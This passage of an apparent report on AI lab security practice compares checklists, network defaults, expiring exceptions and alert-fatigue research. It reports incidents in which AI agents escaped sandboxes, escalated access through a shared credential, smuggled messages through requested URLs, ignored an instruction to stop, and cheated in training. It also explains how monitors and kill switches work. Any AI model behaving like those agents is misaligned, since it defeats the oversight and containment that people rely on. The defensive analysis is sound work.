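| Test the sandbox | The sandbox is sealed, but the model can break out through an unknown flaw | The transcript of a supervised escape attempt, with a fix for each weakness found |
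| Confirm that the task is solvable | The model can't reach its target, so it looks for another way to finish | A recorded solution in the same environment, from shortly before the run |
| State the scope | The model attacks a real system that it takes for part of the exercise | The exact prompt, with the targets, permitted actions and network limits |
| Monitor live | A run goes out of scope for hours before anyone notices | A planted violation, with the times when the monitor stopped the run and a person responded |

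Evidence matters because a tester can enter "isolation verified: yes" from habit, just as a pilot can say "checked" without looking. A better form has space for the result, such as "14:05, requested an outside page through the package server, connection refused". A tester could still invent a result, but would have to do so deliberately.

Under the first item, Anthropic wants the sandbox's only outside connection to be to the model, and it wants testers to keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox. A tester who only tries to open one web page hasn't verified either requirement.

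The sandbox test is the most demanding item. Testers first have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's settings, then tell it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. They do this under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. A failed escape is hard to interpret, because the sandbox may be strong or the model may not have tried hard. Testers could find out which by leaving a known weakness in a copy of the sandbox and seeing whether the model finds it.

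Testing can also invalidate an earlier check. If an engineer changes a network setting while repairing a weakness, the isolation check from that morning no longer applies. Pilots have a similar problem when a runway change forces them to reset the flaps. Degani and Wiener generally advise against repeating checklist items because crews take repeated items less seriously, but they make an exception for the few that can cause an accident on their own if missed. Isolation deserves the same exception, so testers should check it again just before the run starts.

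Testers can easily do the solvability check too early, because a target that worked on Monday may be offline on Thursday. One of the fictional targets in Anthropic's incidents shared its name with a real website. A written scope that gave only the name would not have resolved the confusion, so the tester should also search for the name and change it if it belongs to somebody.

If an evaluation needs internet access, its checklist should let testers answer "not applicable" to the isolation item and record the reason and the approver's name. Otherwise, testers will learn to tick boxes falsely. The surgical checklist allows the same answer for marking the surgical site.

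Some partners run the same evaluation thousands of times, and nobody will read out five items before each run. A program can do part of the checking by blocking each run until an attempt to reach the internet has failed. Boeing similarly left items off the 757's paper checklist if the aircraft's computer monitored them. Some airlines kept those items anyway, because computers can fail. In two of the three accidents that Degani and Wiener describe, a warning system failed to alert the crew to the wrong take-off settings. Somebody therefore has to test the program too, by giving it a sandbox with an open connection and checking that it blocks the run.

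Anthropic's August post describes no inspections to confirm that partners keep their commitments. As with Ontario's checklists, reported compliance could be nearly perfect while no one knows how often the practices are actually used. Asking for the evidence from a few randomly chosen evaluations would take little effort and help show whether this is happening.

Even a checklist that everyone follows perfectly protects only against failures that somebody has thought of. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure made clear that it needed to harden the sandbox itself. Before that disclosure, a company might have verified the isolation of every sandbox and still missed the flaw that let a model out, so its teams would have been consistent but all exposed to the same danger.

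### When paperwork replaces safety

The obvious response to a new failure is to add an item to the checklist. This can produce what Rae, Provan and colleagues (2018) call "safety clutter": procedures, documents and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the actual work safer. In their account, clutter builds up when organisations duplicate a check, apply it to work where the danger doesn't exist, or specify it in more detail than the danger justifies.

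All three could happen at an AI company. A researcher might have to describe the same sandbox on one form for security and on another for the safety case. A test in which a model answers multiple-choice questions without tools might need the same isolation certificate as a hacking test. A tester might have to submit a screenshot of the network settings in a set format, although a program could read the settings directly.

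Clutter is hard to remove because adding an item looks responsible, while anyone who deletes one may get the blame for the next accident. Rae and colleagues explain how clutter arises, but they don't measure how much harm it does. Some evidence of harm comes from aviation, where Degani and Wiener saw that when a list was long, crews tended to set the controls while reading it instead of setting them first and then checking, so the list no longer gave them a second barrier against mistakes. This happened with minor items, but the researchers warned that the habit could spread to vital ones.

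Paperwork can also replace the change it was supposed to support. Dixon-Woods and colleagues judged that the programme had little impact in 11 of the English intensive care units. In those units, the most prominent or only part of the response was a system for collecting infection data. The data had some value, but collecting it is no substitute for preventive steps such as disinfecting patients' skin.

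The owner of a list could review it twice a year and ask which failure each item prevents and whether another check already covers that failure. Counting how often an item catches a mistake is a poor test on its own. Pilots almost always set the flaps correctly, so the flap check rarely finds anything, but dropping it would be reckless. Planting a mistake and seeing whether people notice is more informative. If teams tick an item while the planted mistake is in plain view, the owner should rewrite the item, automate it or remove it.

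### Which security decisions suit a checklist

Checklists suit work with known steps, where missing one is dangerous and somebody can confirm each step before going on. Preparing a hazardous evaluation and opening a new surface both fit this description. When opening a surface, the team confirms that it has an owner, logging is on and the classifier blocks a planted phrase. Granting temporary access to weights also has steps that people forget, such as setting an end date and cancelling the access afterwards. For the first minutes of an incident, a read-and-do list could cover stopping the job, saving the logs and calling a named person.

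A checklist is a poor way to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, whether a safety case is convincing or whether an agent's unfamiliar behaviour is dangerous. People can complete every step and still disagree about what the evidence means, and a tick box for "are the safeguards sufficient?" would hide that disagreement. A release committee could still use a short checklist before it votes, to confirm that every member has read the test results and written down a view before hearing the others.

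Many decisions involve both facts that a checklist can confirm and questions that need judgment. When an engineer asks for access to model weights, a checklist can confirm that she has completed her training and that her laptop meets the security standard. The reviewer still has to judge whether her reason justifies the risk, and a fully ticked form can make it harder to refuse her.

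## Defaults that make the safe choice easy

A default is what happens when nobody makes an active choice. It still applies when everyone is busy or has forgotten, whereas a checklist protects a company only if someone uses it.

Suppose a company's engineers set up 200 sandboxes in a month, of which 20 need the internet. If every sandbox starts with an open connection, and engineers remember to close unneeded ones 70 percent of the time, 54 of the 180 sandboxes that don't need the internet will stay open. Which ones stay open depends on who set them up and how busy those engineers were. If every sandbox starts closed, all 180 get the same protection, and reviewers have only 20 requests for access to consider, though they may still disagree about those.

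Defaults also change which choice takes effort. An engineer has to act to close a connection that is open by default, but if her sandbox is sealed, the less safe choice takes the extra work, such as filling in a form and waiting for a reply. The sealed sandbox also makes her mistakes easier to notice. If she forgets to request a connection, her job fails within minutes, whereas nothing seems wrong if she forgets to close one.

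### Presets, ready-made routes and rules for doubt

The simplest kind of default is a preset configuration, such as a network that blocks outside connections until someone allows them. A bad preset repeats the same mistake wherever people leave it unchanged. For example, OpenAI gave many of its research jobs the same credential for its package server. The agents needed only that credential to leave each other messages on the server, and they later used it as their first step towards administrator rights. OpenAI has since removed it from new jobs.

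Security engineers often use the term "paved road" for a secure, ready-made way of doing a task that is quicker than building one's own. For example, a company might offer a sandbox that starts in ten minutes, with isolation, logging and a live monitor already working. An engineer who would need two days to build her own will normally choose the standard one, even if she has no interest in security. But nothing forces her to, so she may still build her own if the standard one breaks often or lacks a tool she needs.

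A default rule, such as "stop unless cleared", sets what people do when they can't settle a question in time. If a company never writes one down, its default in practice is to continue, because a job keeps running unless someone stops it.

The alternative to a default is to ask a person every time. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used to protect users by requesting permission at each turn. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), users approved about 93 percent of these requests. The company also reports that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the actions may have been harmless. A sandbox with preset boundaries can allow harmless actions without asking.

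### How strongly defaults influence people

Much of the research on defaults concerns personal choices such as organ donation and pensions. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an experiment in which 82 percent of people chose to be organ donors when donating was the default, 42 percent when not donating was the default, and 79 percent when they had to choose without a default. The default of not donating therefore had a much larger effect than the default of donating. In a study of new employees, 86 percent joined a pension plan when the employer had preselected it, compared with 50 percent when they had to sign up.

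*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

The results varied widely around the average. In 46 of the 58 results, the default had a statistically significant effect in the intended direction. In ten it had no significant effect, and in two it backfired. Chance accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. This suggests that engineers who see a security default as pointless bureaucracy are more likely to abandon it.

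The effort of switching away from the default made no detectable difference. But few of the studies varied that effort much, and the two people who rated it for each study agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.58). Real organisations can vary it a great deal. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement.

Researchers disagree about how far such averages can be trusted, because journals may reject studies that find nothing. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and concluded that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, but they caution that such tests can mislead when results vary so much. The wider research on nudges, which are changes to how people encounter a choice, looks more doubtful. A 2022 analysis by Mertens and colleagues put the average effect of nudges at 0.43 standard deviations. Maier,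 Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and reduced it to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43, so it remained unclear whether these nudges work on average. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, have since extended the dispute to climate policy.

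The Replication Index blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that an average effect near zero doesn't mean every nudge fails. The correction by Maier and colleagues assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91 percent of the published effects are positive, so under that assumption many negative results must have gone unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects and a few had large ones.

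The post also calculates that the positive effects average 0.26 even in the corrected model. This supports nudges less than it seems to, because if true effects averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly the spread in that model, the positive ones would still average 0.24. The calculation shows that nudges differ in their effects, which both sides accept.

The dispute gives security teams a reason to measure a new default's effect instead of assuming a 27-point gain. The dispute matters most for defaults that people can change with a click. A firewall's effect depends much less on psychology, because an engineer can't ignore it the way she can untick a box.

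### Measured results from sign-in and storage

Some of the clearest security figures concern multi-factor sign-in, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In February 2022 Google reported that it had switched this on for more than 150 million people, and that break-ins to their accounts had fallen by half. In May Microsoft reported that organisations using its security defaults, which include multi-factor sign-in, experienced 80 percent less compromise than its customers as a whole.

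Neither company ran a controlled experiment. Google began with accounts that already had a backup way to sign in, and the organisations that keep Microsoft's defaults may differ from those that don't. The figures also combine the effect of the default, which gets people to use the second proof, with the effect of the second proof, which keeps attackers out. A default would spread an ineffective measure just as widely, but without protecting anyone.

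Published results are harder to find for cloud storage. Since April 2023, Amazon's S3 service has blocked public access to new storage areas, called buckets, by default. Older buckets kept their settings, so a company that changes a default also needs a plan for everything its staff created before the change.

### Anthropic's network block and agent controls

As part of a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Engineers who start jobs there no longer decide whether each job should be able to reach outside systems, though someone still has to decide which connections to open, for which jobs and for how long. The company also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. An account that loses this access is refused by default until someone grants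 it again.

A default protects only the systems it is installed on. The evaluation incidents Anthropic disclosed in July took place in a partner's environment, so a block on Anthropic's own clusters could not have prevented them.

In October Anthropic went further and restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic had found that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after being told to stop before that step, and that other models had used link-shortening services to get round the limits of their web tools. A closed connection doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. The restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anyone who wants to reopen access therefore has to provide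 the proof, but people still have to judge how much is enough.

Anthropic plans to add controls against accidentally running agents with weaker protection, but has not described how they will work. The servers that run the models could block any agent without a monitor unless it has an approved exception. In the case Anthropic disclosed in August, agents started without monitoring because they had inherited old instructions. A server check would have blocked them regardless of their instructions.

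With such a control, employees would no longer have to remember the right settings. The organisation would still need to decide who may deliberately choose weaker ones, and for what reasons.

OpenAI makes a good argument for putting defaults on the servers. Raj reports that the company considers the code for individual research jobs a poor place for critical protections because many teams write it and it changes often. The server software that runs the models has fewer and more uniform paths, so engineers can add a protection there once and it will apply to every job.

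### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has also adopted default settings. The Insider reports that when the company resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, after the September pause, the models had no internet connection. OpenAI also has a rule for cases of doubt, which is a more unusual measure.

OpenAI aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

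Responders could easily disagree about how much evidence of danger justifies stopping a job. One might stop it on a suspicion while another waits for proof. The rule removes that judgement, because both should pause the job unless they have proof that the alert is false. It would probably have changed the response to the June 2026 alert, when staff confirmed that the activity was real but let the test continue.

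Responders still have to decide what counts as conclusive and how much of the surrounding work to pause. A reviewer who clears alerts too readily can defeat the rule without openly breaking it. At Anthropic, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about training environments as false, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. OpenAI could similarly require a specific explanation, such as a log entry showing that an engineer ran the suspicious command herself.

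The rule also depends on people answering their pages. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody responds within a short time. When Anthropic's new monitor for its test environments detects an escape attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives some idea of how much time the rule allows. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A pause half an hour after that alert would have come more than 29 hours before the breach. As with Anthropic's new monitors, hindsight probably makes this result look better than it is.

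During the September escape, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing it three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. A rule requiring people to stop a job is of little use if the kill switch doesn't work.

Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, takes at most 35 seconds to carry out a decision to stop a job. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that model output also stops if the system goes down, which engineers call failing closed. An attacker therefore can't disable Control Room to run the models without it.

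Even then, the underlying research process may keep running, although it can't get any more output from a model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A program that an agent has already started could presumably keep running too, so responders may also need to shut down the sandbox.

OpenAI wants to apply similar reasoning to whole training runs. In September it wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In such a run, the model learns by trial and error. A run without the documentation would stop even if nobody had found a problem.

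### An exception from request to expiry

Any strict default will sometimes block legitimate work, so staff need a way to get an exception, which is a recorded permission to depart from the default. In this invented example, a researcher is testing whether an unreleased model can understand newly published software flaws. Her sandbox has no outside connection, and on 2 March she asks for one.

| Part of the record | Entry |
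|---|---|
| Reason | The test needs flaw reports from the same day, and the company's internal copy is a week old |
| Scope | One sandbox may read pages from one public website |
| Owner | The researcher's team lead, by name |
| Approver | A network engineer from another team |
| Compensating measure | A fixed list of pages, a full log, and a monitor that ends the run if it requests anything else |
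| End date | 16 March at 18:00 |
| Return to the default | The firewall deletes the permission, then a program tries the website and confirms that the connection fails |

The compensating measure restores some of the protection that the exception removes. An agent with permission to read a website can send information out by writing it into the address of the page it requests. OpenAI found agents passing messages in this way during training. If the agent can only request addresses from a fixed list, it can't add information to them.

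The owner of an exception is a named person, because everyone in a team can assume that someone else is keeping track of it. If the owner leaves the company, their manager takes over the exception or closes it.

On 13 March the owner gets an automatic reminder. The test is running late, so he asks for another week. The approver treats this as a new request and reads the log before answering. She sees that the monitor ended one run when the model tried to follow a link to a page that wasn't on the list. She checks that page, leaves it off the list and extends the permission to 23 March.

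At 18:00 on 23 March the firewall closes the connection automatically, even if the owner and the approver are both on holiday. Any job still using the connection then fails, so a reminder goes out beforehand.

In April two other teams ask for the same access. The company responds by updating its internal copy every day, so nobody needs the exception any more. Repeated requests like these usually mean the ready-made route is missing something.

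### When exceptions become permanent

Without end dates, exceptions build up quickly. If reviewers grant four a month and nobody closes any, 96 are open after two years. If each expires after two weeks, only about two are open at any time. A company with 96 open exceptions can still truthfully say that its network blocks traffic by default, but an outsider learns very little from that. A better measure is the share of jobs that run with the default settings.

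Exceptions also stay open because closing one takes effort and brings its owner no benefit. The owner may not be sure what still depends on it, and will get the blame if something breaks. Automatic expiry reverses this by requiring effort to keep the exception open.

The number of exceptions can be misleading if one of them is very broad. An exception for a single test affects one sandbox, but an exception for a server that every sandbox uses, such as OpenAI's package server, affects them all.

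Workarounds do similar damage and leave no record. An engineer who can't get a connection approved might download the files on her laptop and copy them across, or run her test in a colleague's sandbox that already has an exception. OpenAI looks for one kind of workaround by constantly checking whether anyone is running models outside Control Room. When a company finds a workaround, it should also ask why someone needed it. If approval takes two weeks for a job that takes an hour, reminding people of the rules is unlikely to change much.

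### The cost of a false stop

A false stop is a pause in response to a false alarm. Suppose a pause leaves 2,000 chips idle for eight hours at $3 an hour each, which costs $48,000, and an undetected breach would cost $20 million. If pausing would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real breach is above 0.24 percent (48,000 / 20,000,000). Three responders who put that chance at 1, 5 and 20 percent should therefore all pause, even though their estimates differ widely.

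If a breach would cost only $200,000, however, the chance would have to exceed 24 percent to justify pausing, so none of the three should pause. Stopping every job after every alert would make decisions consistent, but many would be wrong. This is a good reason to apply "stop unless cleared" only to severe alerts, as OpenAI does.

False stops also cause harm that is harder to express in money. A false stop can delay a test that would have shown a model to be dangerous. If false stops are frequent, staff may start clearing alerts carelessly to avoid them. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety cases and stricter alignment requirements slow its releases. But as CIOL points out, it has not published how often Control Room stops jobs or how many of those stops were false. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether its rules strike a sensible balance.

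Stopping late can also waste work. In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after finding signs that the model was learning to cheat.

Stopping a system can also be unsafe. A paused training run can't attack anyone, but pausing a model that screens a company's network for intruders may let an intruder in. The rule for a system like this should name a replacement, such as a simpler filter or a human team, that takes over before the model stops.

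Companies can make unnecessary stops less disruptive. If a training job saves its progress every few minutes, engineers can restart it from the last saved copy and lose little work, so responders have less reason to argue about whether to stop it.

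## Decisions under heavy workload

Every exception, referral and alert takes up a reviewer's time. She can read the logs behind each case when she has three, but not when she has sixty, and she may then approve a request she would have refused in a quieter week. Workload is therefore a source of occasion noise, and managers can do more about it than about most other sources.

### Why delays grow suddenly

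Suppose one reviewer can clear an average of 10 access requests a day. If requests arrive at random and vary in how long they take, a standard formula gives the average time from arrival to decision:

time in days = 1 / (10 − requests arriving per day)

| Requests per day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | Half a day |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day |
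| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days |

Going from 8 requests a day to 9.9 adds less than a quarter to the work but makes the delay 20 times as long. This happens because the reviewer can't use idle time on a Tuesday morning to handle requests that arrive on a busy Wednesday, and at 9.9 requests a day she has almost no spare time to clear the backlog. The formula describes long-run averages, and delays are longer when requests arrive in bursts, for example before a release.

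The same arithmetic gives her a strong reason to hurry. If she spends a sixth less time on each request, she can clear 12 a day, and the average delay falls from ten days to about half a day. The requesters will be delighted with the shorter wait and won't know which check she dropped to achieve it.

### Why most flags are false

Monitors add to reviewers' workload, and most of their flags can be false. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent jobs, and 10 of them do something dangerous. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones produces 9 true flags and about 100 false ones. The monitor classifies about 99 percent of all jobs correctly, yet a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right about 92 percent of the time.

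People who forget how rare threats are expect far more alerts to be real than actually are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection in 2000. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists the problem among the main causes of alert fatigue, in which analysts respond less carefully as alerts keep coming.

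Cutting the false-alarm rate would help far more than catching more of the dangerous runs. If engineers cut the rate to 0.1 percent, the monitor would raise about 19 flags, and nearly half would be real. A monitor that caught all ten dangerous runs at the existing false-alarm rate would raise 110 flags, of which only 10 would be real.

### What analysts face

Real alerts can be much worse than this example. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million network alerts generated at an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01 percent of them related to successful attacks. Nobody read them all, and from 2020 a program handled some automatically. The network is unusually open to outside researchers, so a company's figures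 could be different.

Most of these alerts were detections of something real. About 49 percent were benign triggers, meaning the software correctly detected something that had a legitimate explanation, and at least another 27 percent came from failed attacks. Ignoring alerts more efficiently would not have been enough to solve the team's problem, because 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period did not appear in the alerts.

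Analysts disagree about how much false alarms matter. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners, of whom 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives. They also interviewed 21 practitioners, who attributed most false positives to benign triggers, such as an old version of Java that the organisation has decided to keep. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. The two results may conflict less than they seem, since some analysts don't count a benign trigger as a false alarm.

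Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 breach at the American retailer Target, where a new malware detector raised an alarm about the software criminals were using to steal customers' card details. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The researchers also note that some security centres judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals.

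*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) points out that firms that handle alerts for several customers have to keep switching between them and can see little of each customer's business. A central security team at an AI company has much the same difficulty when it takes requests from dozens of research groups.

It is less clear that false alarms make people judge individual cases worse. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers at a university played junior analysts. Each judged 50 reports of a user who had logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86 percent were false for the other. The second group took about 40 percent longer. For its median member, 33 percent of escalated alarms were real, compared with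 80 percent in the first group. The second group did not miss significantly more real attacks.

The researchers treat the lower figure as a loss of accuracy, but the mix of alarms could account for most of the gap. Suppose everybody escalates 80 percent of real alarms and 20 percent of false ones. With 25 of each, as in the first group, they would make 20 correct escalations and 5 wrong ones, so 80 percent of their escalations would be correct. With 7 real alarms and 43 false ones, they would make about 6 correct escalations and 9 wrong ones, or about 40 percent correct. In the experiment, both groups judged about three-quarters of their alarms correctly. The sessions lasted less than an hour, so the experiment can't show how months of false alarms affect people.

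### Missing what is rare

People also miss things simply because they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in a long series of images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

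People are even more likely to miss very rare targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a phone game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

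Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that many misses are hasty responses. People get used to answering "nothing there" and press the button too soon, and they make far fewer errors if they can correct their last answer. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review later studies in which the effect persisted despite a forced delay before each answer, and even when an eye tracker showed people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and blamed lapses of attention.

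Sawyer and Hancock found in 2018 that people became worse at detecting malicious emails as the share of such emails fell, so this effect isn't limited to searching pictures of luggage. The exact percentages from picture searches don't apply to security reviews, though, because reading a log is a different task.

A monitor partly counteracts the effect. In the earlier example, 0.1 percent of all runs were dangerous, compared with about 8 percent of flagged runs. Reducing false alarms therefore gives reviewers fewer flags to read and a better chance of noticing the real ones.

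### Approving what an AI agent does

Engineers who work with AI agents make many small security decisions, because an agent may need permission for each command and most commands are harmless. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), more than the 93 percent in the company's earlier account.

Anthropic also tested how carefully people make these approvals. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

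The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than an engineer with access to her own company's servers. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic replacement. The fall from 17 to 5 percent looks like fatigue, but people who get through more than 50 requests may be those who click fastest. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomise how many harmless requests each tester sees before the dangerous one.

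Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. If a company adds approval requests, its staff may therefore end up making fewer decisions themselves.

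### The parole judges

The best-known study of tired decision-makers has a similar problem with the order of its cases. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. Prisoners succeeded about 65 percent of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65 percent.

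Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year, in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, that the cases did not come up in random order. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

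Andreas Glöckner raised another difficulty in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (2016). Granting a request took about seven minutes, while refusing one took about five. A judge who can tell that the next case will be long may take the break first, so the cases just before a break tend to be quick refusals. In Glöckner's simulations, this habit made the success rate fall during a session even though the simulated judges never got tired. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect, so a smaller one may still exist.

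The study is therefore poor evidence that a security reviewer will become stricter before lunch. It is more useful as a warning about measuring fatigue from a company's own records. If reviewers leave awkward requests until the end of the day, their late decisions will look different from their morning ones even if they are just as alert. Giving reviewers their cases in random order for a few weeks would remove this bias.

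### Anthropic's backlog of training environments

By Anthropic's own account, its process for reviewing training environments could not keep up with the workload in spring 2026. The company's tools for detecting cheating in training had grown from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment, before and during each run. But a person still had to rule on each environment the tools flagged, and faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could filter or repair them.

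Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Engineers traced the fault to several wrong settings in code that had become messy over time.

The company used the month-long freeze in April to rebuild this software and the review process, and to repair individual environments. Environments now have to follow an agreed specification. The flagged environments, more than 10 percent of the production mix, each had to be repaired and recertified before they could be used in another training run.

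A freeze on new environments lets staff clear a review backlog, but the backlog will return if environments then arrive faster than staff can review them. Suppose 12 environments arrive each day and staff can review 10. The backlog grows by 2 a day and reaches 200 after 100 working days. During a freeze, staff can clear it in 20 working days, or about a month. If 12 a day then start arriving again, the backlog will be back at 200 after another 100 working days, unless the company has also made reviews faster or environments better, both of which Anthropic tried to do.

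The backlog may not explain why reviewers dismissed some true flags as false, since Anthropic hasn't said how often this happened or whether it was before or after the freeze. Another possible reason is the base rate. With the invented monitor from earlier, only 8 percent of flags are real when one run in a thousand is bad. If one environment in ten is bad, 10,000 environments produce 900 true flags and 90 false ones, so 91 percent are real. A reviewer who had learned to expect false alarms in the first case would be badly wrong in the second.

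Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating, to find out how much damage flawed environments can do. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, to a greater degree than the company's production models did. This is an extreme case, and a few wrongly dismissed flags probably do much less harm. Still, the result makes dismissing a flag a more serious decision than it looks to someone with a hundred to clear.

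### Reducing the queue and sorting it

Limiting intake deals with the cause of the overload. In the first example, cutting requests from 9.9 a day to 9 reduces the average delay from ten days to one, without anyone working faster. A company could limit each research team to five unreviewed environments at a time, so a team that wants to add a sixth has to help fix the others first.

For alerts, the equivalent is to write better detection rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites earlier research that found rules too unspecific, and takes up its criticism of machine-learning tools that sort through large numbers of alerts only after the rules have produced them. But a lazy way to make a rule more specific is to add an exclusion for whatever caused the last false alarm. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exclusions accumulate and persist. They are effectively exceptions, so they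 need owners and end dates too.

Sorting requests by risk changes which ones wait longest, though the total work stays the same. Suppose 2 of the 9.5 requests that arrive each day are high-risk, and the reviewer drops other work to handle them. Their average time to a decision falls from two eight-hour days to one hour, while the average for the others rises from two days to two and a half. This is worthwhile if the sorting is right. If it's wrong, a dangerous request joins the slower queue, where reviewers expect nothing serious. Under heavy workload, some requests in that queue may never be reviewed, so a manager should track the share that never get a decision.

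### Checking dismissals

Requiring a reason for each dismissal, as Anthropic's tighter criteria might, makes it harder to clear a flag out of habit. But people are worse at giving correct reasons than at making correct decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 analysts at a European security centre six cases from the centre's own alarms. The analysts judged 83 percent of cases correctly, but only 39 percent of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who explained well.

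This evidence comes from one small team, but it suggests that a reason is more useful as something for a colleague to check than as proof that the decision was right. For example, a colleague can compare "scheduled scan by the security team" with the scan schedule. The form should not accept "looks normal", because a colleague has no way to check it.

Writing reasons also takes time. If it cuts a reviewer's capacity from 10 requests a day to 9, and 8 arrive each day, the average delay rises from half a day to a full day. A company could require reasons only for flags on its most capable models, where wrongly dismissing one would do the most harm.

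Having a second reviewer check a random sample of dismissed flags takes less time than having them recheck every one. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's verdict. Suppose a team dismisses 1,000 flags in a month, and 20 of them were real. A sample of 50 has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one real flag, and a sample of 100 has about an 88 percent chance. Sampling at this rate will find a common mistake within a month or two, but it can easily miss a single disastrous one.

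Planted flags can test reviewers more directly and may also keep them alert. Airport scanners already insert images of fictitious weapons into scans of real luggage. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter that appeared in 10 percent of images, and found that adding images with a known target improved detection of the real targets without increasing false alarms. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. When there were two possible targets, people improved mainly on the one that the planted images showed more often. A company that always plants the same fake password theft would therefore mainly train its reviewers to find password thefts.

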